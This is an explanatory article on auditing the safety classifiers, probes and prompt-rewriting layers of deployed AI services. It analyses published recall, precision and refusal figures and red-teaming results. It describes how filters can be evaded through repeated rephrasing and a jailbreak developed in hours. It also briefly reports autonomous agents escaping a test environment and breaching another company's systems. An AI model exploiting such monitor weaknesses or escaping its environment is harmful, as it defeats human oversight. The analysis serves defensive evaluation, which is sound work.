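# Auditing the input-screening and prompt-rewriting layers of deployed AI systems

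## What happens to a prompt before the model answers it?

Many providers of commercial AI services run programs on a prompt (the text the user sends) before a language model answers it. These programs may check the prompt, pass it to a different model, or change its wording. A provider may want to avoid giving strangers help with weapons or hacking, for instance, or to turn a vague request into one the model handles well.

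A screening layer judges a prompt, or a prompt together with the answer being written, and decides whether the request goes ahead. A rewriting layer changes or adds to the user's prompt before the main model receives it. Auditing these layers means measuring how often they make mistakes and how they affect the answers. Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade* (2025) that audits of language models examine either the bare model or the finished application, and miss the "middle layers" in between.

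### One request, step by step

Suppose a chemist at a small drug company asks Claude Fable 5.1 to suggest changes to a molecule so that it binds better to its target. Fable is a family of models that the US company Anthropic offers to the public. The service's behavior described here is real.

The same prompt can be screened differently depending on the account that sends it. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, which has looser ones and goes to vetted organizations. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), organizations apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. An auditor with an ordinary account therefore sees only the ordinary screening.

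Account checks work only for facts the provider can verify. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

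Next the service assembles everything the model will read. Besides the chemist's sentence, this may include notes from earlier conversations, uploaded files and web search results. Anthropic tells users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that its checks cover all of it, so a passage in an uploaded toxicology paper can trigger a block even if the chemist's own question is harmless.

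Some services also change the prompt before it reaches the model. In an invented but ordinary case, a user asks an image generator for "a dog on a beach", and a rewriting layer passes the image model a paragraph about a golden retriever, wet sand and low evening sun. The user gets a prettier picture but may never learn that the rewriting layer added those details. Rewriting takes more forms in text services. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) includes among them documents that a search adds to the prompt, standing instructions from the provider or an app developer, the user's own history and preferences, filters that remove material, and rules about format. Different companies may control different parts of this process, and each usually sees only its own. If screening comes after rewriting, the screening layer judges the rewritten prompt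 instead of the user's original.

The prompt then goes through an input check. If it passes, the main model starts writing while a classifier checks the answer and can stop it partway through. The main model may also decline, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. An auditor who receives a refusal has to work out whether it came from the screening layer or the main model. After the exchange, slower monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many requests.

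### How a screening layer reaches a decision

The most familiar design is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model trained to sort text into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic trains its own on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. One rule, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is that the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The provider can adjust the classifier by editing these rules. To reduce false alarms on biology questions in the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution, updated the training data to match and retrained the classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

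Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question, because a reply that looks innocent alone can be dangerous as an answer to a particular question. The change made the system harder to defeat, but it used about 50% more computing power than the old pair, which is a large increase to apply to every message when nearly all of them are harmless.

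A probe gets around much of that cost by doing without a second model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that hold its intermediate results. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations at the current token (a word or piece of a word), w for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the formula adds very little computation. For an open model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier with four billion parameters.

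A probe is harder to train than to run, because the training data has one label for each whole exchange, while the probe must score every token before the answer is complete. If two exchanges open with the same innocent paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph toward 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely harmful. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not get an exchange flagged. The resulting probe caught almost as many attacks as a fine-tuned classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is the error our chemist would care about.

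The final design joins the two in a cascade, in which a cheap check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. The probe watches every exchange. When its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and the system combines the two verdicts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

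The scores in this formula are logits, or logarithms of the odds. Zero means even odds, and a positive score means that harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives +2.0 (about 88% likely harmful) and the classifier gives −3.0 (about 5%). The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or roughly 44%. The provider's cutoff determines whether that score stops the answer. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on attack attempts agreed less with each other than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

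The cascade ran in a shadow deployment, where it classified live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. So out of every 110 exchanges the probe escalated, about 109 would have gone through after the second check. A lightweight detector that raises many false alarms is therefore tolerable at the front of a cascade, because the false alarms use some of the provider's computing time but have almost no effect on the user. The complete system needed 3.5% of the computing power that the older pair of classifiers used.

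Cunningham and colleagues built and tested it against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the 0.05% does not carry over to classifiers that cover whole professions, several of which Fable 5 has. Fable 5's cybersecurity screening also uses a probe followed by a trained classifier, according to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model on June 9, 2026. Claude Opus 5, a less restricted Anthropic model, works the same way, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also runs a cascade, but its low-compute stage checks more broadly for any text related to biology.

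A probe needs the activations of the model it guards, so only someone who holds that model can run one. A company that rents a model over the internet can add its own classifiers but not a probe, and the same is true of an outside auditor. For cybersecurity, at least, Fable 5 must begin to process a prompt before the probe has anything to read. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes flagged prompts as never reaching Fable 5, which cannot be quite right for cybersecurity prompts.

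### What follows a flag

A flag is a screening layer's decision that a request falls in a restricted category. (An escalation inside a cascade does not count, since the user never feels it.) The service can then do one of four things:

- It blocks the request and tells the user.
- It sends the request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback, and tells the user.
- It does the same without telling the user.
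- It lets the main model answer but makes the help worse, again without a word. Fable 5 had a safeguard of this kind at launch, for requests about building rival frontier models, until a public outcry led Anthropic to make it visible, as the software developer Simon Willison reported.

Fable 5 is a useful example of a disclosed design because Anthropic has written down what happens in each product, and the products differ.

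| Where the request arrives | What follows a flag | Where the switch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and phone apps | An Opus model answers in the same conversation | A notice, and a label on the answer naming the model |
| Apps, with automatic switching turned off | The conversation pauses; the user can edit the message or send it to another model | A notice of the block |
| Programming interface (API), default setting | No answer | A refusal code, usually with a category |
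| API, with fallback turned on by the developer | A fallback model answers | The response data names the model that answered and marks the handover |

Our chemist, working in the app, would probably get an answer from Opus 5, since Anthropic lists drug design among the topics that Fable's biology classifier flags. A flagged cybersecurity request goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Help Net Security reported the same routing for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. After switching, the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

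Developers connect their own software to the model through the API, which most independent testers also use. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five possible categories for a refusal: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. A refusal can also have no category. The API returns refusals as successful responses, not errors, so a developer who only counts errors will miss them.

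Testers can easily miss that the fallback model wrote an answer. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handover mark, because no model declined them. Anyone who counts marks will therefore undercount the answers that Fable did not write, and has to read the field that names the answering model instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event and left no sign of it in the text of the answer. Evaluators who wanted Fable's own results had to search the logs and remove the tasks that Opus 4.8 had done.

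Even when Anthropic tells a developer about a fallback, the developer's customers may not learn of it. If the chemist used an AI laboratory assistant that another firm had built on the API, Anthropic would tell that firm about the fallback, and the firm would decide whether to tell the chemist.

### Right flags and wrong ones

A screening layer gives a yes-or-no verdict on each request, and each request is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented for a service with 100,000 requests, 200 of them harmful.

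| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless request | 400 false positives | 99,400 true negatives |

Five rates follow from these counts, and published claims about classifiers often turn on which one the author has picked.

- The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful: 200 of 100,000, or 0.2%.
- The flag rate is the share of all requests that the layer flags, rightly or wrongly: 580 of 100,000, or 0.58%.
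- Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags: 180 of 200, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags: 400 of 99,800, or 0.4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful: 180 of 580, or 31%.

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier that flags only one harmless request in 250 can still be wrong about two flags in three. A provider can read its flag rate from its logs, but to calculate the other rates, someone has to decide which requests were harmful, and much of the difficulty is in making that decision.

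Definitions of "harmless" also differ. Anthropic's August 2026 post on the biology safeguards defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, which includes dual-use work (work with both good and bad applications) such as virology and molecular design. The flag on our chemist's question is correct by that definition but a false positive by the one above, because the chemist means no harm and the request does none. Neither definition is dishonest, but they can give very different false-positive rates.

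Anthropic also accepts many errors that fit its own narrower definition. It builds what it calls a "safety margin" into its classifiers, so they flag some requests that are very likely benign. It made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A false refusal occurs when a layer blocks a harmless request or acts on it in a way that weakens the answer. Fallback makes false refusals harder to count, because someone who gets a slightly worse answer from Opus 5 may not know how much worse it is, or whether Fable would have done any better.

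### What an auditor can reach

In a query-only audit, the auditor sends prompts and sees only the answers and any labels that a customer would see. The auditor can write plainly harmless prompts and count how many get flagged. Sending the same prompts to a control model, a second model without the layer under test, helps separate the layer's effect from the model's ordinary behavior. Good controls are hard to get from outside. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a provider could supply one by letting evaluators query its model with the classifiers switched off, an option customers don't have.

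The next level is evidence from the provider, such as logs of which prompts were flagged, the rules behind a classifier and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can't learn a classifier's precision on real traffic without this evidence, so the auditor depends on the provider to hand over complete and honest records.

Writers on AI auditing often call this middle ground "grey-box" access, but they define it differently. Charnock and colleagues use the term for limited access to the model's internals, such as its activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, the prompts in force and the service's configuration, but not to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate label, "outside-the-box", for things like source code and internal evaluation results. The forensic meaning is more useful for screening layers,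 because auditors can learn more about false refusals from a log of flags than from activations.

With full internal access, the auditor can run the classifier and the probe directly, move the thresholds and see what changes. Providers have a serious reason to resist giving this access, because evaluators would learn weaknesses in the safety classifiers that could help attackers if the information leaked. Charnock and colleagues, who favor wider access, concede this risk but think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and similar controls from other industries can probably contain it.

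Auditors allowed on site may still lack more basic kinds of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe one such case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved.

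Goyal and colleagues also measured how far one resource can substitute for another in an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. That is encouraging for outsiders who want to test whether a filter flags one group's harmless prompts more than another's. But access to the model's internals was decisive when the task was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. The targets in both experiments were more than a thousand small classifiers trained for the purpose, so it is only a plausible guess that the pattern holds for a service with hundreds of millions of users.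 If it does, outsiders would be at a disadvantage in detecting hidden rerouting, which is a similar task to catching a swapped response.

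## How accurate is a screening classifier, and what do the published figures mean?

A classifier gives each request a score. The provider sets a decision threshold, or cutoff, and the service acts on requests whose scores reach it. Lowering the cutoff can raise recall without making the classifier any better.

### Choosing the cutoff

Take again the invented service with 100,000 requests, 200 of them harmful. Suppose its classifier scores every request from 0 to 1. Three different cutoffs might give these results:

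| Cutoff | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 2,900 | 97% | 2.9% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 400 | 90% | 0.4% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 130 | 40 | 65% | 0.04% | 76% |

All three rows come from the same classifier. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 14 more harmful requests and flags 2,500 more harmless ones. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 flags 360 fewer harmless requests and misses 50 more harmful ones. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every cutoff, and a provider that publishes both rates has disclosed one point on it. Recall alone is almost uninformative, because a classifier that flags every request has a recall of 100%.

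Anthropic once tested a prototype fairly close to that extreme, built to put resistance to attacks ahead of everything else. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the company's first generation of classifiers, reports that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, trained on the same set of rules, refused about 1.74% of traffic and also let fewer attacks through. Changing the cutoff cannot improve both numbers, so the better training must have lifted the whole curve.

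Some of that improvement came from training examples on harmless topics, such as school chemistry and gardening. When Sharma and colleagues added them, robustness against attacks rose by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained on ordinary chemistry questions gives them lower scores. The provider can then lower the cutoff to catch more attacks without flagging more of the ordinary questions.

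A company can set the cutoff from either end. Sharma and colleagues started from the false positives. They had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, so they tried many pairs of cutoffs and kept the pair that caught the most attack attempts within three limits:

- At most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations.
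- At most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat prompts.
- At most 5 points of extra false positives on OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse too much.

OpenAI instead started by choosing a target for recall. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its coding models, describes a monitor whose first stage looks for any text about cybersecurity. OpenAI set that stage's cutoff to find at least 90% of such text. Readers can't tell much about the classifier's quality from this target without the false-positive rate at the same cutoff. OpenAI states that it puts recall ahead of precision and that its safeguards will sometimes block low-risk work as a result. Anthropic made the same kind of choice when it gave Fable 5's classifiers their wide safety margin.

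### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

A classifier with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still flag mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 95 of the harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 1.9%, or about 53 harmless requests flagged for each harmful one.

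The general formula is

precision = (R × b) / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

where R is the recall, F the false-positive rate and b the base rate. Since b is tiny for something like chemical weapons, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Here is the same classifier, with R and F unchanged, on different mixtures of requests:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
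| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% |

A test set that is half attacks and half harmless requests would therefore make this classifier look nearly perfect, although about 98% of its flags in live use would be wrong. Raising recall to catch all 100 harmful requests would still leave precision near 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 16%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in about 105,000 harmless requests.

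A classifier with low precision can still be worth using. Stopping 95 people who want help with a nerve agent may well justify 5,000 mistaken interruptions, depending on how much harm each interruption does. But if a provider publishes only a low false-positive rate, readers may assume that most flags are correct, which is usually false when harmful requests are rare.

When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate in a provider's logs sets a ceiling on the classifier's false-positive rate but no floor on its recall. In this example, the classifier flags 5,095 of 10 million requests, or 0.051%, which is almost the same as its false-positive rate of 0.05% because nearly all the flags are mistakes. A broken classifier that flagged one request in 2,000 at random would also have a flag rate of 0.05%, but it would miss 99.95% of the harmful requests.

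### Where the test requests come from

Providers test classifiers on labeled test sets, public chat collections or live traffic, and the figures from each need reading differently.

In a labeled test set, every example is already marked as harmful or harmless, so a tester can calculate recall and the false-positive rate directly. Both rates depend on which examples were chosen. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on chemistry questions from two exam-style benchmarks, where every flag is a false positive. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Working chemists would not see a false-positive rate of exactly 26%, because their everyday questions differ from GPQA's. The seventeenfold gap still suggests that the classifiers tend to flag difficult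 chemistry even when it is harmless. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the smaller ones had too limited an understanding of chemistry.

Public chat collections such as WildChat contain messages people really typed, and several companies can test on the same collection, which makes their results easier to compare. Usually nobody has labeled the conversations, so testers assume that nearly all of them are harmless and count each flag as a mistake. Results on WildChat may also differ from those on a particular service, since it records other people's conversations with another company's product. Cunningham and colleagues set their own copy of the older two-classifier system, and the exchange classifier that followed it, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, the older system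 refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The WildChat rate was higher than the live rate for both systems, and more than double it for the exchange classifier.

An overall average from such a collection can hide much higher refusal rates for some users. Sharma and colleagues selected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That added share is about nine times the 0.38 percentage points that the classifiers added on a sample of all Claude.ai conversations.

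A shadow deployment gives the most realistic flag rate because it runs on live traffic, with requests in their true proportions. Only the provider can run one. Someone must read the flagged conversations to learn which flags were correct, and even that doesn't identify the harmful requests the classifier missed. The count also differs slightly from real use because a shadow deployment doesn't interrupt users. In real use, a chemist whose question set off the classifier might reword it three times and collect three more flags.

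### Anthropic's figures

The best-known figure for the first generation of classifiers is a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals. Sharma and colleagues measured it by comparing refusals with and without the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paying users. The rise amounts to a net 19 additional refusals. If that number varies like an ordinary random count, the true rise could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The version that refused 1.74% of traffic used broader rules on weapons of mass destruction, so the breadth of the rules may matter as much to users as the quality of the classifier.

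The same researchers measured recall with an automated test. They assembled 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, using attack techniques that were absent from training. They discarded attempts that failed even against a model with no safety training. A language model then graded the answers. An attack counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two distinct harmful ones. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them.

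It would be wrong to read the remaining 95% as the classifiers' recall, since Claude's own training had already stopped 14% of the attempts. Of the attempts that would have worked without classifiers, the classifiers stopped at least 81 in every 86, or 94%. This distinction matters more in another of the team's tests, which used a sample of prompts from human testers. There the success rate fell from about 14% to 0.5%. That end point looks ten times better than 5%, but most of these prompts would have failed anyway. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the ones that would have worked, which is close to their share in the automated test. (These were the prototype classifiers, the ones that refused 44% of traffic.)

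For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how many attacks got through. This is the right way to compare classifiers, because a classifier can't score better simply by flagging more. The best probe, which read all the layers of the main model, let about 1.4% of attempts succeed.

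Two of the researchers' choices make the results look slightly better than they should. They counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged it at any point during the answer, even if some harmful text might already have appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate. They also used the same data to choose the weights for combining a probe with a classifier and to calculate the final score, but this probably made little difference, since equal weights worked almost as well.

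The headline figure for the second generation is 0.05%, from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused, so it is a flag rate. They did not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful. If one query in 100,000 were a real weapons request and the system caught every one, at most 2% of its flags could be correct. If one query in 2,000 were harmful, every flag could be correct and the false-positive rate could be zero. The 0.05% figure is consistent with both cases, although the first seems far more likely for weapons of mass destruction.

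Cunningham and colleagues set their 0.05% against the first generation's 0.38%, which makes the new system look more than seven times as gentle on users. Their own comparison of four systems gives a much smaller gain:

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
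| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system produced about a third fewer refusals than the researchers' own version of the older pair, but more than either of the two designs in between. It clearly improved on cost and on resistance to human attackers.

The cutoff probably explains much of the older system's drop from 0.38% to 0.073%. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to half a point of extra false positives on one part of WildChat and 5% on another, while Cunningham and colleagues held their copy to 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues also count queries, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations. If a query is a single message and a typical conversation contains eight, refusing 0.05% of queries could interrupt as many as 0.4% of conversations. The real figure is probably lower because flags tend to cluster in the same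 few conversations, but the difference in units alone could greatly narrow the gap between 0.38% and 0.05%.

Even the refusal rates in the table need to be compared with care. According to the table's caption in the appendix, they come from the first week after each system went live, but according to the text, the 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment. The systems also came out at different times and guarded different models, so they probably saw different traffic. A fair test would have run all four in shadow on the same requests.

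### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published something that Anthropic's two papers lack, a recall and a precision for the same component. The second stage of its cybersecurity monitor is a "safety reasoner", a language model that decides which category of a written policy a piece of text falls into. OpenAI tested it on two kinds of text:

| What the safety reasoner judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
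| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

So for every 100 restricted prompts in the test, the reasoner correctly flagged about 78 and wrongly flagged about 132 others. For every 100 restricted responses, it flagged about 89 correctly and 280 others wrongly. These numbers look worse than Anthropic's, but OpenAI filled the test with hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and content on the border of what the policy allows. Ordinary traffic would be easier to classify because most of it is nowhere near that border, but restricted requests are also much rarer there, which would tend to lower precision. Precision on live traffic could therefore be higher or lower than 37%.

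A reader also cannot work out the false-positive rate, because OpenAI did not state how many of the test examples were harmless. There must have been at least 2.8 harmless responses for every harmful one, or the reasoner could not have made 280 mistakes. For the first stage, which passes text about cybersecurity on to the reasoner, OpenAI gave a target recall above 90% but no precision. If the first stage misses one harmful prompt in ten, as its target allows for cybersecurity text in general, and the reasoner catches 77.8% of the rest, the two stages together would catch about 70% of prompts as hard as those in the test. The true share could be higher, because the most dangerous requests may also be the easiest to recognize as about cybersecurity.

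OpenAI also scores classifiers on public test sets, where it reports a single number called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text by reasoning from a written policy, gives the smaller model an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and 79.9% on ToxicChat. OpenAI's internal safety reasoner scored 82.8% and 81.3%. The cybersecurity reasoner is a similar kind of model, and its recall and precision above give an F1 of about 50% for prompts and 38% for responses. Different policies account for some of that gap, but much of it must come from the difficulty of the cybersecurity test. An F1 score also doesn't show the trade-off between recall and precision, which matters most to users. A classifier with 75% recall and 93% precision has the same F1 as one with 93% recall and 75% precision,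 but the second would wrongly flag about five and a half times as much harmless text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a more useful test, which measured the whole monitor instead of each stage separately. The evaluators combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that the company's investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and artificial examples of behavior too rare to appear in the traffic. They found that the reasoning stage performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. A test set that mixes selected traffic with artificial examples has an artificial base rate, so precision measured on it does not apply to live use.

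The same card includes a measurement by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio sent a set of test requests called BioTIER to GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%, so false refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. A lower cutoff alone could explain both changes, or the system could have improved as well. One pair of rates per system isn't enough to tell.

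The BioTIER figures cover the whole service, including refusals by the main model, so they do not isolate the classifiers. In OpenAI's own biology test of the main model alone, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of benign prompts. SecureBio's figure was 4.7%, but the two tests used different prompts, so the 2.5-point difference does not measure the classifiers' effect. Separating the effects would require a control model.

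None of these figures from either company measures precision on live traffic. Precision is one of the easier figures for a provider to produce, because it only requires people to read flagged requests. In the example with 5,095 flags, reviewers could read a random 400 and estimate a precision of 2% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Privacy promises to customers could limit what reviewers may read, but a provider could still publish the result for the traffic it does review.

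### Who decides what counts as harmful

All of these rates assume that someone knows which requests were harmful. In practice, a provider writes a policy, and people or models label examples according to it. The OpenAI reasoner had to find two categories, harmful actions and "high-risk dual use", and the second includes searching for software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Flagging a security researcher who does this for an employer with full permission therefore counts as correct in the 37.1% precision figure, just as flagging the chemist's question does under Anthropic's definition.

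Policies can also contain rules so broad that they classify clearly innocent conversations as harmful. Sharma and colleagues instructed their prompt classifier to flag every conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. Under that rule, flagging a father who is making up a secret alphabet with his daughter would count as a true positive.

Language models do much of the labeling. Sharma and colleagues used models to write the training examples and grade whether attacks had succeeded. They acknowledged that their grader had trouble distinguishing harmless background knowledge from information that would help an attacker, and that it could err in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on another classifier's verdicts, so the probe learned that classifier's judgment, including any mistakes. OpenAI also tested the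 first stage of its monitor against artificial labels. If the model that labels the test resembles the model under test, both may miss the same harmful content, which would make the measured recall too high.

Human experts are probably better at hard cases, but they disagree. OpenAI had cybersecurity experts label the reasoner's test set by hand and calibrate their judgments against one another, but it didn't publish how often they agreed. A separate exercise gives some indication. OpenAI asked testers to report harmful exchanges that the reasoner should have blocked, and accepted a report only if two expert labelers agreed with it. Testers filed 279 reports, and 132 were accepted as real misses. Some of the other 147 may have been rejected for reasons other than disagreement, such as incomplete evidence. Still, the testers had spent a combined 2,151 hours on the exercise, and more than half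 of their reports were rejected. OpenAI also noted that it had since updated the policy, so the labels in those tests followed an older version. A policy update can change a request's label from harmless to harmful, and the classifier's recall changes with the labels.

Labeling errors distort measured precision most when harmful requests are rarest. About 2% of the 5,095 flagged requests in the earlier example are truly harmful. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, they will confirm most of the harmful requests, which adds about 1.8 points to the measured precision, but they will also label a tenth of the harmless ones as harmful, which adds 9.8 points. The provider would report a precision of nearly 12% when the true figure is about 2%. A second reviewer would help if the two make different mistakes, but they may well make the same one if they work from the same ambiguous sentence in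 the policy.

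## How are missed harmful requests counted?

Because a provider's logs don't show which harmful requests got through, the recall figures above come from requests that testers collected in advance. They are weak evidence of how the filter performs against people who adapt to it. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and send it again, and may eventually get past even a very good classifier.

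Suppose a classifier stops a share r of one person's attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Then

chance of stopping all n attempts = rⁿ

If r is 95%, the classifier has probably failed by the 14th attempt, and if r is 99.9%, by about the 693rd. The formula is crude, because a real person may learn from each refusal or keep retrying a hopeless idea. OpenAI measures something close to it for GPT-6 Astra, with the production classifiers removed. Automated attackers hold long conversations with the model and adjust as they go, and OpenAI counts the model as successful over n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

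A fixed test and an adaptive test of Fable 5 at its launch gave different results. An outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, sent the model harmful cybersecurity requests, both plain and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks (methods for getting past a model's safeguards). Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested the same version of the safeguards and within a few hours developed its own jailbreak, which got the model to answer single questions about attacking computer systems. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but the perfect score against 30 known jailbreaks did not predict how the safeguards would perform against a new one.

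Fixed sets of test prompts can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. If the 91.5% comes from prompts of that kind, the older model was at a disadvantage, and some of the gap comes from how OpenAI built the test.

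### Counting failures against effort

Red-teaming means paid or official attempts to make safeguards fail to measure how well they hold up. To account for attackers who adapt their methods, red-teamers report how many attempts or hours they needed to produce a serious failure. Safe makers similarly measure how many minutes a safe resists a skilled person with tools.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a red-teaming program on each of the four systems whose refusal rates appear above. They gave testers access to a guarded Claude model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Language models graded each answer by how many key details it contained, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. A method that produced passing answers to at least six of the eight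 questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

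The rates in the table can't be compared with the 1.4% of attempts that got past the best probe in the fixed test. The 1.4% is based on single harmful answers, while the table counts methods that work on most of the questions, which are far rarer.

The final system's rate is 3.7 times lower than the older pair's, but it is based on a single failure. The last column gives the exact interval for each count, assuming that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate. If 198,000 attempts produce m failures on average, the chance of seeing one or none is e^(−m) × (1 + m). That chance falls to 2.5% when m is 5.57, so the upper end of the interval is 0.028 failures per thousand attempts. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 2.5% when m is 0.025, so the lower end is 0.0001 per thousand. The final system's true rate could therefore be a small fraction of the measured rate, or higher than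 the rate measured for the older pair.

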